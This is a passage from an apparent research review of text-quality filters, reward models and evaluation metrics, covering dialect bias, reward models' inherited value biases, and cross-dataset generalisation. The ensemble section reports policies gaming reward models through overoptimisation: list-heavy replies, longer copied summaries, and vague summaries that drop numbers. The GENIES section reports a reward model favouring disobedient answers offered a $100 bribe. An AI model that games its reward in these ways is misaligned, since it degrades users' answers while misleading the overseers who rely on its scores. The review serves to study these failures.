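The dialect labels are not very reliable, because the classifier that assigned them was trained on tweets. Native speakers checked a sample of pages from another web dataset that it had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages labelled with the lowest confidence and 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the remaining pages were lists of search terms or artists' names. The pages in African American Language were also about a third shorter on average. Some of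 the gap in scores may therefore come from keyword lists and page length rather than dialect.

Genre also affects which texts the filters keep. When the researchers ran the 16 filters on conversation transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets in African American Language, 11 filters were most likely to keep the transcripts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists the loss of minority dialects as a problem and attributes it partly to unreliable software for detecting a page's language.

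### Which reference texts train the best model

Developers usually judge a filter by training a language model on the pages it keeps and testing that model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares four filters this way, each built from a different set of reference texts. Each filter kept the top 10% of pages, and the resulting models all had 6.9 billion parameters and the same training recipe. The Core score in the table averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%.

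| Reference texts | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The best reference texts combined instructions with answers, most of them synthetic (OpenHermes 2.5), and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply (ELI5). They led to a Core score 3.5 points higher than the mix of Wikipedia, web pages and books that approximates GPT-3's reference texts. That mix came second on Core but last on MMLU, though the MMLU scores are so close to guessing that their order may be noise. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a public dataset filtered with hand-written rules instead of a quality classifier, scored 36.9 on Core, which is higher than two of the four sets of reference texts achieved.

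Li and colleagues also checked whether the best filters agree with people. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labelled about 500 web pages as useful or not useful for training a language model. One filter, a language model prompted to say whether a page is helpful, ranked a useful page above a useless one about 82% of the time. The best and worst of the simple classifiers both did so about 73% of the time. But in tests with smaller models, training on the prompted filter's selection gave a Core score of about 28.5, while several of the simple classifiers led to scores above 31. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose pages that are individually good but too similar to one another.

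### Why filtering helps

A common explanation is that a filter makes the training data more like the reference texts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective samples of web text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter.

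As the filters got stricter, the models became steadily better at predicting the reference texts only when those texts were the ARC-Easy questions themselves. If the common explanation were right, this should have happened with every set. With the others, prediction improved at first and then got worse. For OpenOrca (instructions with answers) and KnowledgePile (specialist web text), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

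This happens because the scoring formula is a ratio, so a page scores well both by resembling the reference texts and by being unlike the ordinary web. A strict filter therefore matches only the least web-like part of the reference set. To check this, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten groups by filter score. As the filter became stricter, the models predicted the top group steadily better and the bottom group much worse. A rival method that samples web pages to match the whole reference set produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but had lower benchmark accuracy.

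Another experiment tested whether filtered pages could train a better model than the reference texts. OpenOrca is too small for a fair comparison, so a filter trained on it selected the top 20% of the web data to serve as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. A second filter was then trained on the same set, and a model trained on that filter's top 1% of pages reached 53.8%. But the new reference set was filtered web text, and the second filter may have worked mainly as a stricter version of the first. The result doesn't show how filtered pages would compare with an equally large supply of real OpenOrca text.

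The scores can also depend on accidental features of the reference texts. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and a classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the negative examples were of matching length. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have it. The GPT-3 filter, by contrast, gave longer articles higher scores.

### A test of whether the score measures quality

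Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of quality that needs no reference texts. By their definition, dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text at least as well as a model trained on B does:

L(trained on A, tested on B) ≤ L(trained on B, tested on B)

where L is the average prediction loss. With perfect training, no dataset could do strictly better than B on B's own text. Real training is imperfect, however, and a model may learn faster from cleaner text.

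They first tried the test on data whose quality they controlled by shuffling the words in a varying share of documents. Models trained on collections with less shuffling generally did better, even when tested on collections with more, as one would hope. The exception was training on unshuffled text. The filter's scores produced no such order. When they divided web pages into bands by OpenOrca score, bands from the middle came out better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%.

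A dataset can fail this demanding test for reasons other than poor writing. Excellent mathematics papers, for instance, might teach a model little about sports reports. But the result is evidence against treating the score as a single scale of usefulness for training. The researchers think filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, and they found no reference set that was best on every benchmark.

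### Filters that work across languages

The best evidence for a shared standard comes from filters that work in a language they were not trained on. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that quality is a measurable density of information and logical coherence rather than a matter of taste. If so, a classifier trained to recognise it in one language should recognise it in others. Their classifiers process each page with a multilingual model that represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages.

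A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages in nearly the same order as a French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Billion-parameter models trained on French pages averaged 41.5% accuracy when the Nordic classifier selected the pages, 40.9% when the French one did, and 39.5% with no filter. The Nordic filter, which had no French training examples, did about as well as the French one. Its small lead means little, because changing only the random sample used to train a filter could shift the French results by 0.8 points.

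However, the reference texts changed in language but not in type, since in both cases they came from the same multilingual collections of exam questions and of instructions with answers. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned formatting that these collections share across languages, and their experiments cannot rule this out.

Another of their results may support the same conclusion. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan correlated at only 0.71 with the French one, although these languages are much closer to French. The researchers suggest that similar but not identical grammar lowered the correlation. But this classifier also had a broader set of reference texts, including chatbot conversations and text derived from Wikipedia, which could explain the drop.

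### What a benchmark can settle

A benchmark can show which filter produces the better model for a given set of tasks, model size and training budget. This is a fairer test than checking how well a filter recognises its own reference texts. But someone has to choose the tasks, and a filter can gain simply by selecting pages that resemble them. Among the reference sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, ARC-Easy itself led to the highest accuracy on ARC-Easy.

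A benchmark score also reflects a whole collection of pages, so it cannot show that the filter ranked any two pages correctly. A page may be useful only because the rest of the collection has nothing like it.

Different benchmarks can also favour different filters. According to *FineVision* (2025), Pouget and colleagues found that keeping only web images with English text raised a model's scores on Western-centric benchmarks but made it worse at understanding other cultures and serving poorly represented socioeconomic groups. Deas and colleagues note that benchmarks used to guide language model development are unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer who chooses filters by scores on those benchmarks would probably see no drop when a filter removes it.

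## Reward models built on different pretrained models

The simplest text-quality filters are trained from scratch, so their scores depend almost entirely on their training examples. A reward model starts from a base model that has already trained on far more text than any set of preference pairs contains. If the preference pairs alone determined how a reward model judges answers, reward models trained on the same pairs would rank answers the same way regardless of their base model. Several teams have tested whether they do.

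### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers usually test a reward model on hand-picked answers, so they can miss preferences they didn't think to look for. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with a method they call exhaustive token search. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the scores to get a complete ranking of one-token answers. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in a model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in one built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code.

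They did this for ten public reward models with high scores on RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3. The rankings varied widely, even among models trained for similar purposes. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model from each family. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom".

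Neither answer is wrong, so the reward models' disagreement is closer to a difference in taste than in accuracy, even though their training labels were the same.

### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the measurement beyond a single pair of words, using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to study what people's word choices reveal about them. The dictionary covers agency words, which concern the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). Many entries are only stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion turned "win" into "winter".

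They also wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording ("ever", "of all time", "in the world"). Each of the ten reward models ranked 263 words from the dictionary for each question, and the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. They used ranks because scores from different reward models have no common scale.

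When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If two groups follow bell curves and d is 0.4, they overlap a lot, and a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

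The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy trains on the scores. On average, the top ten tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models' bias towards agency is therefore only relative to Gemma, since their top tokens still included more communion words than agency words.

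The 2025 paper found that reward models overvalue common tokens, and a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them high whatever the question. The questions about the worst thing help check for this. The reversal makes familiarity an unlikely explanation for the agency and communion results. The check gives less clear results for a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only care clearly reversed for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher both times, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly as answers to either question than like a value.

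Different developers trained the ten models, often on different preference data, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. So the comparison alone can't show that the base model causes the difference.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the bias comes from the base models, it should appear in them before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and measured the probability that each model assigned to 82 nouns from the dictionary as the next word. As with the reward models, Llama ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma did as answers about the best thing, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing.

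This held for both the assistant and the pretrained versions, so the difference was present before post-training. It may not come from the pretraining text, since Gemma and Llama also differ in design, size and vocabulary.

The researchers also found a way to express the whole difference between two language models as a reward. In RLHF, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by exp(r/λ), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

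r(x, y) = λ log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

where π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the trained one, and c(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Nothing in the formula requires that anyone actually trained π₂ from π₁. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

As an invented example, suppose Gemma answers "Love" 50% of the time and "Freedom" 5%, while Llama answers "Love" 10% of the time and "Freedom" 40%. The log ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's is 2.08 for "Freedom" and −1.61 for "Love". But a junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, so it would top the list even though both models would almost never produce it. To prevent this, the researchers multiply each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom"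 then scores 0.47, "Love" −0.48 and the junk token practically zero.

The weighted score was tested on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When the copy was compared with the original, those ten words had the highest scores.

For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token out of about 85,500 was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting marker for bold text, and "Love" was second lowest. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one, and the gap generally grew with model size. All 21 comparisons used the same question, about the greatest thing ever, so they don't show how far the difference extends to other subjects.

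None of this explains how the bias gets into a reward model, which no longer has the layer that predicts the next word. Preference data probably contain few pairs that compare love with freedom, so the features the base model already computes may determine the ranking. This is plausible, but Christian and colleagues note that nobody has yet traced the mechanism inside the network.

### Training on identical pairs

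To isolate the base model's effect, the researchers trained their own reward models from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the full vocabulary.

During training on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The ranks stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

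The researchers trained further models on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap between Gemma and Llama shrank as the number of pairs grew. The researchers estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

That figure doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and was still there after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between another team's Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, which had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may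 also preserve its biases.

These runs are good evidence that the base model causes part of the difference, since nothing else changed. They are weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones, and training every weight might erase more of the bias. They also tested only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and tracked the training runs with just one question.

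The bigger limit is that nearly all the evidence concerns one-word answers. People rarely want those from a chatbot, and a preference for the word "freedom" might have little effect on the score of a 300-word reply about choosing a career. Christian and colleagues point out that the 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found similar patterns, but that search didn't cover ordinary replies.

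### Changing only the random seed

Two reward models can differ even if they share a base model, because training is partly random. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same version of Gemma, with the same data and settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. But a reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so this spread doesn't show that the models would rank any two answers differently.

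In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had already run a more careful experiment. They pretrained five copies of T5, an old Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, a number that set the initial weights and determined which sample of a large web corpus each copy saw. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models on each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. They added a term to the training loss to keep each reward model's scores centred near zero, so that scores from different models could be compared.

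The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the training distribution. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on replies from a helpful assistant (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models agreed much less when choosing among responses from a different model. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same response as best.

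| Responses to choose from | Chance | Summaries: same pretraining seed | Summaries: different seed | Assistant replies: same pretraining seed | Assistant replies: different seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 8 | 13% | 66% | 50% | 64% | 54% |
| 32 | 3% | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

Some of these disagreements may be trivial, since the best two of 32 summaries could be almost equally good. The scores give a better idea of how much the models disagree. The average summary scored 0.67. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks averaged 2.88 on its own scoring, 2.63 when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 when scored by models with a different one. The improvement over the average summary was therefore about 89% as large when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by models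 with different pretraining.

Most of the improvement in these figures is common to all the reward models, so they share much of their standard. But about a quarter of it depends on which reward model does the scoring, even though all of them had the same design and were trained on the same preference pairs and on text from the same corpus. These differences did not show up in their accuracy on familiar data. Training a policy with one of the reward models also increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

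A pretraining seed changes both the initial weights and the sample of text, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what would happen if the text came from a different kind of source. Christian and colleagues' base models were pretrained on different text, but they also differed in many other ways. Isolating the effect of the text would require two models of the same design, pretrained on different corpora and then trained on the same preference pairs.

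### What averaging several reward models repairs

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, the models were pretrained with different seeds, while in others they started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the seed for preference training.

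A single reward model and two kinds of ensemble each picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary summaries from the same policy. The single model's picks won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. For assistant replies, with 32 to choose from, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order.

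The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the mistakes it was supposed to detect. The researchers therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. Ensembles again beat single reward models on both tasks. Different pretraining gave a further significant improvement for summaries but not for assistant replies.

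Averaging the scores of several reward models cannot remove a mistake that all of them make. When a policy was trained on an ensemble's scores for assistant replies, the share of its replies written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data, so the labels did not obviously favour them. In a second task, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third, which rewarded summaries of news articles for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary has less in it to get wrong.

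All the ensemble members scored these outputs higher. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members' scores tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad answers in familiar data, but far from those data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is one cause of overoptimisation, in which a policy's scores rise while its outputs get worse. Agreement among reward models with similar training is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right.

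### Choosing a base model for accuracy

The base model also affects how well a reward model does on questions that have a right answer. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters. They used the same small preference dataset throughout and tuned the learning rate for each model. At the time, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were based on Llama 3 models. Replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%, and the most reliable alternatives came from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

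Reward models built on different pretrained models can have similar average scores but different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on a combination of two preference datasets. On RewardBench 2, the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 73.3, and the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8. The Qwen-based model scored higher on mathematics (71.6 against 61.7), and the Llama-based model scored higher on safety (89.6 against 79.8). Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics, and the reward model seems to have inherited that strength.

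Post-training matters as well as pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B from different stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. A reward model built on the raw pretrained model scored 72.9 on RewardBench. One built on the version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, scored 84.2. The next two stages, which train on preferences and then on answers that a program can check, lowered the score to 81.6 and then 80.2. Malik and colleagues found no such decline on their own benchmark, where reward models built after the same three stages scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. They used far more preference data, which may have made the starting model matter less, but the difference in benchmarks could also explain the result.

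Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for signs that the pretraining text had an influence. They measured how well each model predicted samples of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site, as a rough indication of what it had trained on. Adding these measurements to a formula that predicts reward-model scores cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This is only weak evidence, because with so few models, five extra variables can improve a fit by chance, and a capable model may predict a text well without having trained on it.

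### Why a reward model should share the policy's lineage

A reward model's accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful it will be for training a particular policy. Malik and colleagues took the supervised fine-tuning version of Tulu 3 8B as their policy and trained it separately with each of 17 reward models. They also used reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models and two trained on different prompts.

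| Reward models built on | RewardBench 2 score | Score when choosing the best of 16 answers | Policy's score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, various stages (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their scores are not comparable with each other.)

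The policy scored 54.1 before training. Training with any of the nine Tulu-based reward models raised the score to about 60, even though the reward models' benchmark scores differed by almost 20 points. The Llama-based reward models were more accurate on the benchmark and better at choosing among the policy's answers, but training with them barely improved the policy. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't remove the difference in training results.

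Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their post-training, so different pretraining text cannot explain the mismatch. The Llama-based reward models also chose well among Tulu's answers, so the cause cannot be a simple failure to judge Tulu's writing. The mismatch may arise only as the policy changes and starts producing different answers, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

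Part of the reason may be that reward models have a slight preference for text from their own base model's family. Malik and colleagues found this preference when they had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Qwen, whichever preference data the reward models had trained on. Other researchers have reported a similar preference in LLM judges. A preference for another model's style could steer a policy away from what it does well, though nobody has tested that explanation.

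The lineage result rests on one policy and three mismatched reward models, all built on the same starting model. The researchers did not try Qwen-based or Gemma-based reward models. They compared only models that split text into the same tokens, because mixing tokenisers complicates the training code. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, rather than download the finished one.

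## Judges trained on one set of human ratings and tested on another

Christian and colleagues kept the preference pairs fixed and changed the base model. The opposite experiment keeps the judge's design fixed, trains it on one collection of ratings, and tests it on another of the same kind. If both collections record the same standard of quality and the judge has learned it, the judge should be about as accurate on the second collection as on the first.

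### Translation metrics on medical text

Machine translation suits this experiment because WMT, a yearly competition, collects human ratings of translations. Developers train metrics on ratings from earlier years and test them on the next year's ratings. But WMT often uses the same kinds of text each year, such as news, so a metric may do well partly because the test resembles its training data. In 2022 the organisers nonetheless described metrics trained this way as robust to different domains.

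In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested that claim on biomedical abstracts. Linguists with medical experience marked the errors in each translation and how serious they were, producing about 25,000 ratings in 11 language pairs.

A metric's agreement with human raters depends partly on the translations being rated, so comparing its agreement on the two kinds of text would not settle the question. For example, it is hard for any metric to rank translations that are nearly all good, and 72% of the biomedical segments contained no errors, against 45% in WMT. The researchers therefore compared metrics that differ in how much training they use. Surface metrics such as BLEU use no training and count the words or characters that a translation shares with a professional translator's version (the reference). BERTScore compares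 the two texts using a pretrained language model, but is not trained on human ratings. COMET starts from a pretrained model and is then trained on human ratings.

Surface metrics and pretrained metrics without ratings agreed with human judgements better on biomedical text than on WMT text, while metrics trained on ratings agreed less. The lead of the rating-trained metrics over the surface metrics shrank, and in some cases disappeared. A harder biomedical test doesn't explain this, because it should have made all of the metrics do worse. A pretrained model that is weak on medical vocabulary is also an unlikely cause, because COMET, which is trained on ratings, and BERTScore, which isn't, both use XLM-RoBERTa. The most likely cause is the training on ratings.

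The researchers retrained COMET on WMT ratings for three language pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the metric orders every pair of translations as people do, 0 if its ordering is no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair. After one pass through each of COMET's two sets of training ratings, τ was 0.333 on WMT text and 0.280 on biomedical text. Ignoring ties, that means COMET correctly ordered about 67% of the WMT pairs and 64% of the biomedical pairs. Before any training on ratings, τ was 0.118 on WMT text and 0.071 on biomedical text, so training on WMT ratings helped a great deal on biomedical text too. Further passes caused no sharp fall in τ on biomedical text, which rules out the idea that COMET first learned to judge medical translations and then forgot how.

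Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to the training data raised τ on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Training XLM-RoBERTa further on medical writing without ratings improved BERTScore but not COMET.

The argument depends on surface metrics measuring quality equally well in both domains, and they may not. Medical writing has fixed terminology, so sharing words with the reference could be a better sign of quality there than in news. That would shrink COMET's lead even if COMET worked equally well in both. The study also covers only one new domain. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text, so switching to BLEU because of these results would be a mistake.

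### Informal translations

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) found a similar weakness in casual writing. Language models translated English sentences with and without an instruction about the intended reader. One sentence, "I am glad that you agree", was a sarcastic message between two friends. The French translation used the formal *vous* without the instruction, but with it the model used *tu* and wrote a lighter, more natural sentence.

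An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the instructed translations higher scores on average. XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, gave them lower scores in all five languages studied, by 0.014 to 0.049 on its 0-to-1 scale. The LLM judge preferred the instructed translation while XCOMET preferred the other one in 21% to 50% of cases for conversations and social media posts, and in about 10% of cases for more formal text.

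The LLM judge's scores matched human ratings more closely than XCOMET's did. One native speaker per language rated 160 translations for how well they preserved the meaning. The judge's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.73 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for XCOMET.

Merx and colleagues suggest that XCOMET's training data contained too little informal text, but their results also point to the reference translations, which they describe as rather formal. The score from ChrF++, which only counts shared characters and words, also fell when the instructions were added, by 3.7 to 11.1 points. ChrF++ has no training data, so its fall must come from the references. XCOMET may have scored casual translations lower for the same reason. The LLM judge also had an advantage because it was given the instruction. The biomedical study is better evidence about training data because it included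 metrics that would have revealed a problem with the test itself.

### Early tests of reward models

Researchers began running similar tests on reward models in 2023. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a small reward model trained on English summaries and machine-translated its test set into French, Spanish and German. They translated the articles and summaries separately to see which mattered more.

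| Article | Summaries | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating two summaries into French should not change which one is better, so a difference in taste between two groups of raters cannot explain these drops. Errors by the translation software could explain some of them. Unfamiliar responses caused larger drops than unfamiliar prompts, and the model also became overconfident about the unfamiliar responses. In another test, the researchers replaced words in the articles at random. Accuracy fell less than they expected even when the articles were complete nonsense, which suggests that the model judged the summaries largely without using the articles.

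Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of training and test sets, most with clearly right and wrong answers. In one of the stronger results, a reward model built on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming problems picked the right answer to 84% of US history questions.

The model did much worse on tests designed to expose particular mistakes. For example, after training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. To check whether the model lacked the ability to do better, the researchers trained it on up to 650 examples from the test's distribution, with misleading cues removed. It then got nearly everything right on most tests. So the model could usually recognise the right answer, but its original training had not taught it to prefer that answer.

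The reward model seemed to prefer familiar text. It chose the response with the lower perplexity in 70% of test pairs, but the correct response in only 66%. There is little evidence that it learned this shortcut from training pairs in which the more familiar response was usually correct. Its mistakes were only slightly more like the shortcut's after training on data where the shortcut worked well (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in the pretraining text stand out more to the model, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

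### Six preference datasets

The most detailed recent test, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), uses datasets that developers train on. Three are about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Le, Cao and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on all three datasets in the same category.

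The first table shows the pairwise accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on each helpfulness dataset's own labels.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On every test, the model trained on the same dataset did best, by 4 to 12 points. The others all still beat chance, so the three datasets have something in common. But the 79.3% alone would give a developer a poor idea of how the HelpSteer3 model does on Anthropic's data.

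The harmlessness results look different.

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless test | PKU-SafeRLHF test | RAIL test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

For harmlessness, models trained on either of the other datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Reward models built on Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. This would be very surprising if the datasets had incompatible standards of harmlessness. Across both model families, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness.

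The researchers were mainly interested in weak-to-strong generalisation, an experiment on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, stands in for the people. It learns from half of a dataset's true labels and then labels the other half. A larger model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels, and the researchers hope it will do better than the teacher.

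Success on the teacher's own dataset says little about other datasets, so Le and colleagues use three measures. Let A_w and A_m be the accuracies of the teacher and the student, S the dataset they trained on, and T a different one:

gain at home = A_m(S) − A_w(S)

gain elsewhere = A_m(T) − A_w(T)

net transfer = gain elsewhere − max(0, A_w(S) − A_m(S))

Net transfer subtracts any accuracy the student has lost on the ratings it was trained on, so a method gets no credit for improving on other ratings by forgetting what it learned.

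Gains on one dataset did not always carry over to another in tests of SEAM, a method in which a larger teacher model writes out reasons and a smaller student model uses them to choose each label. With Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the student beat the teacher on that dataset, 91.3% to 88.0%. On Anthropic Harmless, the teacher scored 63.6% and the student 55.1%, which is not far above guessing. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the student gained 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.7 on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer of −5.7.

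### What anchoring repairs

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damages a model's general knowledge of what makes a good answer, by pushing its internal features towards whatever separates winners from losers in one dataset. Their remedy, anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training. For each response, it adds to the training loss a small multiple of the squared distance between the student's final-layer features and the copy's. The student can still learn from the labels, but the added term discourages its features from moving far from where they started.

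For the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the student's accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 itself, from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback. Across all experiments, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three measures.

Stopping training early or penalising changes to the weights also helped in the HelpSteer3 experiment, though less consistently. Too strong a penalty made the results worse. The best student had changed moderately from its starting point, so the pretrained features needed some adjustment.

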